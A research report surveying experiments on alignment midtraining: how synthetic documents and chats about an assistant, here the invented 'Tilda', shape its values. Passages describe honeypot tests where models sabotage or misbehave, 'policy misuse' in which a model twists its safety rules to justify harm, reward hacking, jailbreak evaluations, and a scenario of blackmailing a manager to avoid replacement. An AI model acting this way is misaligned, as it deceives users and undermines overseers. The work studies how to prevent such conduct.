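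This is one of the cleaner comparisons of format because both versions contain nearly the same information. But it compares documents with an unusual kind of chat, in which a user asks the assistant about its values and the assistant describes them. In most alignment chats, the assistant applies its values to somebody's problem. For example, the baker would paste in her plan, and the assistant would point out the rent without mentioning its own character.

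Chats of this second kind can change a model's behaviour very efficiently. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which users face ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots fell from 22% to about 1%. In the honeypots the AI itself faces the dilemma, so the model had to apply to its own conduct the kind of advice it had learned to give users. These rates are not directly comparable with the 65% and 19% from the story mixture, which come from a different experiment, but they show that not all chat data has the weakness of the converted chats.

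Google DeepMind found a similar division when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on both documents and chats. The documents included Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a Gemini with the desired traits. In the chats, the assistant showed those traits while answering difficult requests for advice, without mentioning the list of traits. The documents were much more effective than the chats alone at teaching the model to state the traits.

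The chats changed behaviour more reliably than the documents did. The four tests of behaviour differed from the training data in form or subject. In one, the model plays a therapist and another model, playing a client, tries to get it to endorse delusions. In another, an auditor has five turns to make the model violate a given trait. In the other two, the model works as an agent under pressure to break rules or to protect itself. Chat training improved the results on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Midtraining on documents improved most of them and often added to the effect of the chats.

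The chats and documents were separate datasets, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of format the way Anthropic's conversion does. The team also spent many weeks on midtraining without a positive result and often damaged the model's general abilities, so a better recipe might have narrowed the gap in behaviour.

Chat data also has a drawback: the model learns the form of the replies along with their values. The team once tried to teach good judgement with examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" Documents partly avoid this problem because they describe aligned replies without training the model to begin or arrange its own replies in a particular way.

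The two formats can therefore serve different purposes, and Li and colleagues got better results from training on documents and then on chat than from training on either alone.

### Reports and questions about animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals*, from April 2026, compares synthetic documents with question-and-answer pairs for teaching a model to consider animal welfare in many kinds of situation, a value that ordinary alignment training largely doesn't address. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model, on about 2,500 documents and another on about as many question-and-answer pairs.

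The documents resemble institutional reports and policy papers. A template combines entries from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject domains, eight document types and seven styles of reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writes the text. The template includes the claim that empathy for other species arises naturally in AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. The documents present concern for animal welfare as part of competent decision-making and associate it with efficiency, innovation and other good outcomes, but none of them instructs the reader to care about animals. The wording is deliberately repetitive, but the subject changes from document to document.

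For the question-and-answer pairs, one model played a user asking a question that an assistant could easily answer without compassion, and another model replied with compassion. The questions were about animals drawn at random from a list.

The researchers wrote a test called ANIMA, with 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and city planning. A judge model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, including whether the answer suggests cheap ways to reduce harm and whether it avoids unwarranted certainty. A refusal to discuss the subject scores badly. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the model trained on question-and-answer pairs.

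Much of that difference may have causes other than format. The loss covered every token of the documents but only the assistant's replies in the pairs, which averaged 74 tokens. The model trained on documents therefore learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, about 27 times the other model's 0.19 million. For this reason, the paper presents the result as a comparison of two complete training pipelines. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and judged the answers, so it may have favoured answers that sounded like its own work.

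The gap shrank when both models were trained further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which is no longer a significant difference. The model trained on pairs had gained 11 points from this unrelated data. The researchers suspect that structural differences between their pairs and the ordinary instructions were responsible. The 74-token replies may have taught the model to answer briefly, which would lower its score on a test with so many criteria. If so, the original score of 40.4% understated what it had learned about animals.

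A second experiment, on the base version of the model, varied the content of the documents and kept their format. The researchers generated 5,400 documents that linked concern for animals to AI assistants and 5,400 that left AI out. The model trained on the first set was noticeably more compassionate. Results also depended on which model wrote the documents. With identical templates, training on text from Gemini produced a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. These were single training runs, again with Gemini as the judge, but they suggest that a difference of eight or nine points between two genres could easily come from the choice of model used to write the documents.

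The study's most useful control is a set of documents about urban density, a subject with similar politics, generated by a matching pipeline. A model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on ANIMA, compared with 44.8% for a model trained on the urban documents. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, even though they never mentioned people, and this effect remained after ordinary instruction training. Both models were trained on the same kind of synthetic report, so the 11-point difference on ANIMA must come mainly from the reports' subject.

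## Who speaks and who is described

A character document is in the first person only if the AI it describes is also the speaker. The magazine column about the baker doesn't qualify, because its "I" is the columnist and the assistant never speaks for itself. If the assistant had written an essay about the same business plan, "I" would have meant the AI whose character the developer wants to teach.

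The developer also has to choose whether the text describes its own assistant by name, AIs in general, or an invented entity such as a robot in a story. A third choice is the kind of claim. For example, the text can state that the developer wants the assistant to be frank, that the assistant tends to be frank, or that the assistant prefers to be frank. Two voices, three subjects and three kinds of claim give eighteen combinations. The table shows four of them, for an assistant with the invented name Tilda.

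| Voice | Subject | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third person | Named assistant | The developer wants it | "Tilda's developer wants it to tell people when a business plan has a serious flaw, even if they were hoping for praise." |
| Third person | AIs in general | They tend to do it | "Show an AI assistant a plan for a café and it will usually tell you if the takings won't cover the rent." |
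| First person | Named assistant | It prefers to do it | "I'm Tilda, and I would rather spoil a baker's evening than let her sign a lease she can't afford." |
| First person | Invented entity | It tends to do it | "I am the talking till in the market hall, and I have told every baker who wanted the corner stall what it costs." |

Each sentence requires a different inference from the model in training. The claim about Tilda's developer affects the model's own conduct only if the model takes itself to be Tilda and assumes that the developer got what it wanted. The claim about AI assistants requires only that the model takes itself to be one. The till's speech helps if the model treats a talking till as a guide to its own behavior, which is a larger inference.

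### The case for an outside narrator

Pretraining text is full of people describing companies, politicians and machines, so a column about Tilda is a familiar kind of text. If a base model readily learns facts from documents, as Anthropic's researchers argue, a third party's description is a natural way to teach it facts about the assistant.

Anthropic applies this rule when it rewrites its drafts. In their published prompt, Kutasov and colleagues remind the reviewing model that it is Claude, then tell it to write as a third party discussing Claude's behaviour, not from Claude's perspective. They probably include the reminder because a model revising a text about itself could easily slip into the first person.

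The rule applies only to the narrator. The prompt allows example conversations and direct quotations from Claude, and tells the reviewer not to penalise them. A third-person corpus can therefore contain a good deal of speech attributed to Claude, which the model also learns to predict.

An outside narrator can also report things that would be less convincing coming from the assistant. The columnist can compare Tilda with a human adviser, or mention that Tilda gave a second baker the same bad news. If the assistant itself says "I am honest", a model trained on human text may have learned to discount the claim, because dishonest people write that too.

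A more basic problem with the first person in ordinary documents is that millions of different people call themselves "I" on the web. An unsigned essay that begins "I would rather give people bad news" gives the model little reason to connect the speaker with the assistant it will become. The text has to identify its speaker, as Tilda does in the table, or the developer has to mark the speaker another way.

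### The case for letting the assistant speak

Minder and colleagues put a special token before each reflection to mark the speaker. They argue that earlier methods, which add discussion of AIs or specifications to the training text, never explicitly demonstrate the desired assistant during pretraining, so post-training has to assemble one from fragments of many speakers. Their reflections train the model on one speaker's responses from the beginning.

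The argument can be put in terms of probabilities. Let c be the text so far, a the marker and y a reflection. Training on the reflection lowers

−log p_θ(y | c, a)

The same marker later appears in the opening of each assistant turn. When a user writes to the finished assistant, the model draws its reply from p_θ(· | c, a), with the conversation in place of the web page. Training on a reflection in which the speaker would ask about the rent therefore shapes the distribution that produces the reply to the baker. The magazine column has no marker, so training on it can change that distribution only indirectly, through what the model learns about the assistant.

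First-person writing needs its own rules. Minder and colleagues let a reflection describe the experience of reading a text, but not personal experiences from outside it, so "When I ran a café" would fail. They also mark down reflections that sound like a to-do list, with phrases such as "I should". When they tuned prompts for several candidate generators, the models broke the rule about voice most often, and breaking it meant rejection. A developer who wants a consistent voice should therefore expect to check for it.

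### The reflection ablations

Minder and colleagues also directly compared first person with third person. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 10 million annotated documents. In the standard version, first-person reflections appear at random points throughout pretraining. Each of seven variants changes one thing about this design, and all the models go through the same post-training.

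They used their four-option constitution test, jailbreak tests and moral dilemmas. The jailbreak tests use harmful requests, many of them disguised or reworded to get past the model's refusals. In most of these tests, an attack counts as successful if any of five replies is harmful. In the moral dilemmas, the model chooses between two actions, and the measure is how often it chooses a risky one, such as deceiving somebody.

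| Change to the standard reflections | Result |
|---|---|
| Third person instead of first | Constitution score close to that of a model without reflections; slightly better than that model on jailbreaks |
| Short summaries of the document instead of reflections | Much the same as for the third person |
| No training on the text of harmful documents, only on their reflections | Much the same as for the third person |
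| Reflection at the end of the document | Clearly lower constitution score; marginally worse on jailbreaks; slightly better on dilemmas |
| Reflections on benign documents only | Worse than standard on the constitution and jailbreaks |
| Reflections on harmful documents only | Worse than standard on the constitution and jailbreaks |
| First-person reasons for refusing instead of reflections | Better on dilemmas; worse on the constitution and jailbreaks |

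The standard version had the best constitution score and the lowest rate of successful attacks. It did not achieve these results by refusing more often, since all the versions refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive.

At this size, the standard model scored 37% on the constitution test and the model without reflections scored 26%, where guessing would give 25%. Changing the reflections to the third person removed most of this 11-point gain. Third-person reflections on the ethical stakes of a text did about as well on this test as plain summaries of the text.

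The content of the two versions was closely matched. The generator's prompt asks for both versions of each reflection together, with the same substance and the same citations of the constitution. The judge that Minder and colleagues used to select the generator marked down whichever version cited fewer of the relevant articles. For the forum thread about the café lease, an invented pair might read:

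> First person: Nobody has asked about the rent. I would ask before she signs, because she will lose her savings if the sums are wrong.
>
> Third person: Nobody has asked about the rent. It is important to ask before she signs, because she will lose her savings if the sums are wrong.

The third-person version does not mention an assistant. Its prompt is an instruction to comment on the text without using "I", not to describe what an AI thinks of it. The experiment therefore changed the subject as well as the grammatical person. It compares an assistant's reaction with an impersonal remark, and a column about Tilda is neither.

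The marker cannot explain the result, because it also preceded the third-person reflections. Both versions trained the same conditional distribution, p_θ(· | c, a). A model may more readily adopt values that a speaker presents as its own. Alternatively, the first-person reflections may have worked better because they resembled the post-training data, in which the assistant also expresses its values in the first person. The model trained on third-person reflections had to change voice between the two stages. Minder and colleagues found elsewhere that some benefits of the reflections depend on such a match, so it could account for much of the difference. Repeating the comparison with impersonal post-training replies would help separate the two explanations.

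The wording of the test may also have favoured the first person. The model had to pick what "you genuinely consider the best course of action", which is a question about its own judgement. A model that had learned the same values from descriptions of someone else might have done better if asked what a good assistant would choose.

Using the first person was also not enough to secure the gain. When the researchers stopped training on the text of harmful documents but kept the first-person reflections, the constitution score fell close to that of the model trained without reflections. Regardless of voice, the benefit may be fragile at this scale, since such different changes can remove it.

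There are also statistical reasons for caution. The test has 678 questions, so a score of 37% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.6 points. This excludes variation between training runs, which the researchers did not measure. On the dilemmas, the standard small model scored only 2.2 points higher than the model without reflections, so changing the voice could not have reduced the benefit by much. The benefit on dilemmas was much larger in their 3-billion-parameter models, but they ran the reflection ablations only at the smaller size.

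This is still the best available evidence on grammatical person, and it favours the first person for short reflections behind a marker. No comparable test of whole documents seems to have been published. Such a test could train one model on a thousand columns about an assistant and another on the same columns rewritten as the assistant's own essays.

### Wants, tends and prefers

The documents that Anthropic compared with chats came in all three framings. Kutasov and colleagues do not say which worked best, so the choice of framing rests mostly on argument.

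A statement of what the developer wants has the advantage of being true when it is written, but it describes the developer rather than the character. A staff handbook may require every waiter to be polite, yet some waiters may still be rude. Similarly, a model that learns only that Tilda's developer wants frankness could predict that Tilda flatters people without contradicting anything it has learned.

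A claim about what the assistant tends to do closes that gap because it predicts the behaviour directly, but it may be false until the training has worked. Google DeepMind's team accepted this when it wrote about Gemini as if it already had the desired traits. Under Anthropic's rewriting prompt, documents should likewise make claims about how Claude behaves. In the drafting prompt, though, Anthropic tells Claude not to make strong, detailed claims about how the company uses the constitution. A columnist can therefore report that Claude is frank with bakers, but should not invent an account of how Anthropic trained it to be frank.

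Describing what a character tends to do doesn't explain much about why. If a document mentions only that Tilda usually points out problems in business plans, the model has little basis for predicting how Tilda would respond to a wedding speech. Including a preference makes the prediction easier, especially when the text explains the preference. An assistant that would rather upset people than let them come to harm has a reason to point out a problem with the rent in a business plan, but much less reason to criticize a harmless joke in a wedding speech.

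The claims can also support one another within a document. The baker's column reports what the assistant did and adds that the company prefers this to her going broke. To compare the three framings, researchers would need sets of documents with the same traits, reasons and examples. Otherwise, a set about preferences will tend to contain more explanation than a set about habits.

### The assistant, its relatives and its inventions

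The strongest evidence for writing about AIs in general comes from Tice and colleagues, whose scenario documents are not about a particular named assistant. Adding these documents to unfiltered training data reduced the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the questions the documents came from, and from 40% to 6% on held-out questions.

The test prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant, so the test shared a broad label with the documents but gave the model no name to recognise. The experiment is good evidence that a model can apply descriptions of AIs in general to the role of an AI assistant. It did not test whether documents about a named assistant would have worked better.

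Anthropic wrote documents about Claude and about AIs in general, but Kutasov and colleagues do not report which worked better. Their stories about admirable AIs are more informative. The researchers intended these stories to change how the model expects AIs outside the Claude persona to behave, and misbehaviour fell.

Experiments with animal welfare documents and with stories about human characters suggest that the subject of a document should probably at least resemble the assistant. Documents about a talking till that advises people about money might therefore work better than documents about a noble spaceship, but nobody has tested documents about a till.

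A document about a specific AI can precisely describe Tilda's attitude to its own developer, or the unusual cases in which Tilda keeps quiet, without claiming that every AI is the same. Documents about AIs in general have wider coverage but are harder to keep true. For example, the claim that AIs don't flatter their users is false of many of them. General documents could also make an assistant too trusting of other companies' agents when it has to work with them.

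### "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?"

A model trained on descriptions of a named assistant may not fully adopt that assistant's persona. Anthropic's models answered questions about Claude differently from questions about "you", and Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign of that problem.

When asked whether Claude would tell the baker about the rent, the model might say yes and explain why, but when asked what it would do itself, it might give a vaguer answer about supporting her dream. An actor can likewise know a character's views without sharing them.

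The gap remained even when the fine-tuning data included conversations in which the assistant gave high-quality answers in line with the constitution. The assistant speaks as "I" in those conversations, so some first-person practice after the documents is evidently not enough to close the gap, though it may have narrowed it.

Kutasov and colleagues found a related problem in behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more under other names, which they picked at random, than under the name Claude. They tested it with versions of a honeypot about sabotaging cancer research. The difference was significant, though the rate of misbehavior under the name Claude was still quite high.

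They suggest that another name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training gave it. An unfamiliar name might have a similar effect by making a scenario look more like fiction. The experiment shows that good behaviour can depend on a name, whatever training produced that behaviour. It doesn't measure the effect of character documents, because Sonnet 4 predates the models for which Anthropic reports using them.

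This matters in practice because companies often rename an assistant. A bank might present Tilda to its customers as "Penny". If the model learned frankness only as a fact about Tilda, it may be less frank with a baker who asks Penny about her plan. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that their model made better choices when the prompt gave it the name of the virtuous being in its stories.

Documents about AIs in general offer some protection here, because Penny is still an AI. First-person reflections might offer more, since they tie the values to the word "I", which stays the same when the name changes. Minder and colleagues could have studied the role of names, because they added one of five facts about the persona's identity, such as the model's name, to about a tenth of their reflections. However, they abandoned the tests they had planned for these facts.

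Until somebody runs such tests, a developer can check its own model for the problem fairly easily by asking each question about values in both forms and running each honeypot under several names. If the model does well only when it is called Tilda, training it on more columns about Tilda probably won't be enough.

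## What the documents contain: rules, reasons and examples of behaviour

A document about Tilda's frankness can contain very different amounts of information. At a minimum it can state a bare rule: "Tilda tells people about serious problems in their business plans." The writer can add the reason, which is that someone who signs a lease they can't afford may lose their savings. A description of Tilda following the rule conveys the habit without going through a particular case. A columnist might write that Tilda reads a plan to the end, looks for whatever could sink the business, and mentions it before praising anything else. A worked example takes one case from the facts to the decision:

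> The baker expected to take £9,000 a month. Rent would be £3,500, wages £4,000 and ingredients £2,700, or £10,200 in all. Tilda told her that the café would lose £1,200 a month and suggested she ask the landlord for a lower rent before signing.

Many documents mix these kinds of content. The magazine column about the baker gives both a case and a reason, and a short story can give the reason through a character's thoughts. Researchers have compared rules with and without reasons, and descriptions against worked examples, but no published experiment seems to compare all four.

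### Rules, reasons and more rules

Developers disagree about how much a constitution should rely on explicit rules. One argument for giving reasons is that they help a model with cases the rules don't mention, such as Tilda and the wedding speech. The argument for rules is that values can be too vague to constrain behaviour in unfamiliar situations. For example, a model that has learned only to care about people's interests might decide that a comforting lie serves them. Li and colleagues think these two views explain some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution.

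Li and colleagues tested both views by writing three specs with the same five core rules. The first spec contains only the rules and what they require. The second adds long explanations of the values and motives behind each rule. The third splits each rule into many subrules and is as long as the second. They then trained Qwen models on documents about each spec, followed by example conversations with written reasoning. They used the same amount of training data for every spec.

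Adding explanations and adding subrules both reduced misbehaviour in the email-agent honeypots. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Explanations reduced policy misuse more than subrules did.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
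| Five rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Suppose Tilda has a rule to protect its clients from serious losses, and it learns that the baker is about to switch to a competing product. It could argue that the switch will cost her money and edit her forecast to stop her from switching. A subrule against editing forecasts would rule out only that. An explanation that the rule exists so that clients can make their own decisions with accurate figures would also give Tilda a reason not to hide an invoice or delay a report.

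This comparison is fairly well controlled. The two longer specs are the same length, so the advantage of explanations over subrules can't come from having more text, and each result is an average of four training runs. But the spec shaped the example conversations as well as the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the documents. Policy misuse is also only one kind of bad reasoning, and the difference between explanations and subrules in Qwen3 is only two percentage points. A constitution could include both explanations and subrules, but Li and colleagues' post does not report a test of that combination.

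The spec that Li and colleagues wrote for their main honeypot experiments contains examples of such reasons. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that a good end justifies harmful means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about the parts of the model's existence that will not last. After training on documents about this spec and then on matching conversations, Qwen2.5 32B misbehaved in 5% of honeypot runs, down from 68%. This drop reflects the whole procedure, so the comparison of three specs is better evidence about the value of explanations.

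### Do the reasons change what later examples teach?

In the cheese experiment, documents gave two models different reasons for the same preferences, and each model extended the preferences in line with its reasons. Baines and colleagues repeated this with six models from different families to separate two possible effects of the documents. Documents that praise American culture may simply make a model more pro-American, whatever it trains on next, or they may change what the model learns from the cheese examples. A developer needs the second effect if the reasons are to guide later training.

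To measure the second effect, they calculated an interaction. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, D means that it trained on the documents and C that it trained on the cheese examples, the interaction is

T(D, C) − T(no D, C) − T(D, no C) + T(no D, no C)

Suppose a model scores 0.5 when trained on neither the documents nor the cheese examples, 0.6 when trained on either alone, and 0.7 when trained on both. The two gains add up, so the interaction is zero. If the model instead scores 0.9 with both, the interaction is 0.2, which means the documents made the cheese examples more effective at teaching the value.

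Of the twelve results, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model had an interaction of 0.16 for American culture and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo had almost none for American culture and 0.20 for affordability. Three of the six models trained on the pro-American documents were less pro-American with the cheese examples than without them.

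These results come from single training runs, and Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring code. Even so, the results suggest that giving reasons in documents does not reliably determine how a model interprets later examples, since it did so for some combinations of model and value but not for others.

### A charter for assigning crews

The toy cheese specs contain no procedure for a model to follow. Baines and colleagues designed the shipping experiment Dispatch to test whether models apply rules they have only read about. The model plays a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages, using a list of each crew's skills, recent work and prices.

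A fictional charter determines the right choice. A crew qualifies only if it meets three conditions:

- Its skill rating is at least as high as the difficulty of the voyage.
- It has completed fewer than three voyages this week.
- It has any specialty that the voyage requires.

If several crews qualify, the one with the fewest voyages this year gets the job. The clerk breaks a tie by choosing the crew that has waited longest since its last voyage, then the one with more recorded deferrals this quarter, and finally the one with the lower registry rank. The charter never mentions price, so the researchers can change the prices to control whether the crew it selects is also the cheapest.

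Seven rules can decide the choice of crew, and the documents contain all seven. The model then goes through elicitation fine-tuning on 8,192 example assignments, in which only five of the rules ever decide the answer. The examples are consistent with the other two rules, the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals, but can be answered without them.

A test on the deferral rule might compare two crews called Pearltide and Foxstar. Each has made 14 voyages this year and waited 18 days since the last one. Pearltide has four deferrals and Foxstar has two, so the charter favours Pearltide. A model that has learned only the five demonstrated rules would skip the deferrals and choose Foxstar because it has the lower registry rank.

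In this experiment, every fine-tuning example showed a choice that put the charter ahead of a better price. Baines and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to a model trained on the charter documents and to a control trained only on ordinary text. Both followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. For GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters, both versions scored 98%. The documents were therefore unnecessary for behaviour that the fine-tuning demonstrated thoroughly.

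They helped with the two undemonstrated rules, but the models still often broke them. GLM-4.5-Air chose the right crew 53% of the time, compared with 19% for its control. Gemma 27B, a smaller model from Google, did so 37% of the time, compared with 26% for its control. The controls scored close to the 20% expected from choosing at random among five crews.

Forgetting the rules does not fully explain this. In one example Baines and colleagues give from a related test, a model asked how it would choose a crew correctly lists both the weekly limit and the deferral rule. In another test, they reminded document-trained versions of Gemma 27B, just before the task, to follow the charter by name. This did not significantly improve the models' choices, but putting the full rules in the prompt did. In the Tilda example, a similar model could explain why it should mention the rent but would fail to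 mention it when given the baker's plan.

The charter may also be an unusually hard test of learning from reasons, because some of its rules are arbitrary and the documents present exact obedience to it as the clerk's main objective. A clerk who thinks about fairness might favour a crew that has had to wait, but could not work out from fairness that the weekly limit is three voyages instead of four. A model can work out more of a clause about frankness from the clause's purpose. Dispatch is therefore good evidence about teaching procedures but weaker evidence about teaching values.

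### Descriptions and worked examples

About half of the documents in each Dispatch corpus contain worked examples, and the rest describe the practice in general terms. Baines and colleagues publish a company memo of each kind, both about correcting errors in the deferral tie-break. The first lists the figures for Pearltide, Foxstar and two other crews, explains that an operator wrongly chose Foxstar by its registry rank, and applies the rules to show that Pearltide was the correct choice. The second explains where the deferral check comes in the sequence, what it is for and how staff should correct a mistake.

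To find out how much the worked examples contributed, the researchers replaced those for the two undemonstrated rules with the same number of tokens of general description. The paper reports that this reduced the benefit of the documents by "a factor of 0.73" for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma 27B. It does not define the factor, which could be the share of the improvement that remained or the share that was lost. The table shows what each reading would imply.

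| Model | Control | Documents with worked examples | Descriptions only, if the factor is the share that remained | Descriptions only, if the factor is the share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% | About 44% | About 28% |
| Gemma 27B | 26% | 37% | About 30% | About 33% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published factors. Losing the worked examples did proportionally more damage to Gemma on the first reading and to GLM on the second. Descriptions alone were less effective in both cases, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

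The Gemma figures may also be noisy. In a separate test of the five demonstrated rules, Gemma 27B followed the charter in 75% of cases after training on the full corpus and 64% after training on the altered one, even though the documents about those five rules had not changed. The altered run also used a different batch setting. This 11-point difference is as large as the whole benefit of the documents for Gemma on the undemonstrated rules, so the 0.35 is weak evidence on its own.

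In a second experiment, which gave clearer results, Baines and colleagues removed the worked examples for all seven rules from the corpus for Gemma 12B. They then fine-tuned the model on ambiguous examples, in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest, so the model had to rely on the documents to infer the motive behind the choices. When the two motives later conflicted, the control followed the charter in 22% of cases, the model trained on descriptions alone in 37%, and the model trained on the usual documents in 65%. Removing the worked examples therefore cut the improvement over the control from 43 percentage points to 15.

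Removing the worked examples from the corpus about profit-seeking clerks made almost no difference. The model chose the cheapest crew in 81% of cases with them and 79% without, compared with 69% for the control. One possible reason is that "choose the lowest total price" is easy to apply from a description, while the charter is a sequence of checks that a model learns better by seeing somebody carry them out. But the control already preferred the cheapest crew, so there was less room for either version to increase that preference.

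The instructions for the descriptions in these experiments allowed short illustrations, and the general memo mentions two crews, one with three deferrals and the other with one. The experiments therefore compare full cases with descriptions that contain an occasional detail. A corpus of bare rules might do even worse than these descriptions.

Baines and colleagues suspect that worked examples help because they resemble the later fine-tuning data. If so, some of what a model appears to learn from character documents is early practice at the fine-tuning task. This explanation would also fit the success of Tice and colleagues' scenario documents, each of which presents a decision and the reasons for it. But it would weaken the larger hope that character documents will help a model behave well in situations for which nobody can write an example.

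Developers can also put the examples in chat data. For its chats, Google DeepMind's team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the relevant parts of the traits document in a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). The team told the model to show the trait without exaggerating it or mentioning the document, then removed the system prompt before training on the replies.

The Dispatch results suggest that extra worked examples in the documents may add little when chats can demonstrate a clause thoroughly. They also suggest that the documents should include several complete cases when a clause covers something that chats cannot easily show, such as how Tilda should act when its developer wants to retrain it. Those cases should probably include reasons, because Kutasov and colleagues found that models learn more from examples that explain why a response is right than from examples that only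 show the right response.

### The undemonstrated rules of Python 4

Baines and colleagues ran a similar test with an invented programming language called Python 4. They wrote a 1,055-word specification and used it to generate 50 million tokens of documents, including tutorials, forum answers and emails between engineers. Many of the language's rules contradict those of real Python. For example, every line ends with two semicolons, and lists start at position one instead of zero.

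The models trained first on the documents and then on up to 1,024 examples, nine tenths of which were solutions to Python 4 problems. These solutions demonstrated four rules but not four others, which were to write logical operators in capitals, to separate the digits of large numbers with underscores, to multiply tables of numbers with the @ symbol, and to read a negative position in a list as an instruction to leave that item out. The researchers then gave the models problems that each tested one rule.

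| Model | Rules tested | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Demonstrated | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Undemonstrated | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Demonstrated | 39% | 91% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Undemonstrated | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Demonstrated | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Undemonstrated | 75% | 68% | 50% |

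These figures are for models trained on Python 4 text in proportion to their size. Before fine-tuning, all three had learned a good deal about the undemonstrated rules from the documents. They applied those rules less often as they were fine-tuned on correct solutions that happened not to use them. The documents still had some effect after fine-tuning, since control models trained without documents about Python 4 almost never followed the undemonstrated rules.

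The researchers found the decline surprising. They had kept only code that a Python 4 interpreter accepted without errors or warnings, so the solutions did not teach the models to break the rules. The models may have learned that Python 4 code looks like the code in the examples, and stopped using features that the examples never included. If character training works the same way, a thousand demonstrations of frankness about business plans could make Tilda less likely to apply a part of its constitution that they don't cover.

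The decline was not uniform. In GLM-4.5-Air, the use of capitals for logical operators fell from 65% to 22%, while the use of underscores in large numbers rose slightly, from 57% to 63%. In a reinforcement learning experiment with a reasoning version of Gemma 4 31B, use of the undemonstrated rules rose instead of falling, but it levelled off at around 20% while use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%. That model started from a much lower level, as it hardly used either set of rules before fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single run, and Baines and colleagues studied Python 4 in less depth than Dispatch.

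The experiment also shows that a test of whether a model has adopted a rule has to check for the behaviour itself as well as the outcome. The models got better at solving programming problems whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules, which at first looked like evidence that they had learned the rules. In almost all of these cases they had found a workaround, such as multiplying two tables with loops instead of the @ symbol. Similarly, a café owner might avoid a bad lease because Tilda helped her find a cheaper shop, even though Tilda never told her that her plan had a problem.

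### Sentences about what the assistant never does

Constitutions contain many prohibitions, and negated sentences such as "Tilda never flatters people" may be a poor way to teach them. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) is named after the failure of models to learn negations in training. Baines and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can learn imperfectly from synthetic documents that contain negations.

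If a hundred thousand documents in a character corpus say that Tilda never flatters anyone, a model may learn to associate her with flattery and miss the "never", because Tilda and flattery appear together in every document. Documents can avoid this by describing what Tilda does instead. For example, "Tilda told the baker that her costs were higher than her takings" shows the same virtue without mentioning flattery.

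In Dispatch, Baines and colleagues followed a similar policy. Their instructions for the charter documents never named the profit rule in order to reject it, and their instructions for the profit documents never named the charter for that purpose. They did not test whether including such denials would have made the corpus less effective.

Some evidence suggests that negated claims can also work. Hu and colleagues' documents claiming that Claude never reward-hacks slightly reduced reward hacking. Their documents claiming that Claude often reward-hacks had a larger effect, but that corpus was over 50% larger. Tice and colleagues' scenario documents also worked, although they describe the bad action as well as the good one. So a document can mention bad conduct without teaching it.

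Some prohibitions are hard to express without naming what they forbid. A developer that doesn't want Tilda to blackmail anyone can still write mostly about what Tilda does instead when it has the chance. In one document, Tilda might find a compromising email about the manager who plans to replace it, leave the email alone, and spend its last day preparing the accounts for its successor. If the document also states that Tilda would never use blackmail, the model can learn from Tilda's behaviour as well as from the statement.

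## Diversity, volume and mixing with ordinary text

A corpus about Tilda can be large without being varied. Ten thousand magazine columns in which Tilda warns a baker about her rent would contain millions of tokens but only one situation. Diversity is the number of distinct document types, situations and phrasings in a corpus, and volume is the number of synthetic tokens. Dose is the synthetic share of all the text the model trains on:

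dose = synthetic tokens read / (synthetic tokens read + ordinary tokens read)

Volume can mean the number of distinct tokens in a corpus or the total number the model reads, counting repeats. The billion-token corpus of Baines and colleagues contains 250 million distinct tokens, which the model reads four times. They call this amount a "dose", but in this report it is a volume.

The dose also depends on which text is counted in the total. Synthetic documents made up half of the midtraining text in Baines and colleagues' experiments and about 1% in Tice and colleagues'. But Baines and colleagues started from models that had already finished pretraining, so synthetic documents made up far less than half of all the text those models were trained on.

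Experiments often change these quantities together. Enlarging a corpus usually adds new kinds of document as well as more of each kind, so diversity rises with volume. If the amount of ordinary text stays the same, the dose rises too. The table uses illustrative numbers to show different ways a corpus for Tilda could grow.

| Corpus | Subtypes | Distinct synthetic tokens | Synthetic tokens read | Ordinary tokens read | Dose |
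|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,000 | 30M | 30M | 30M | 50% |
| More subtypes, same volume | 30,000 | 30M | 30M | 30M | 50% |
| More subtypes and more text | 30,000 | 300M | 300M | 30M | 91% |
| More documents per subtype | 3,000 | 300M | 300M | 300M | 50% |
| Same documents, read ten times | 3,000 | 30M | 300M | 300M | 50% |

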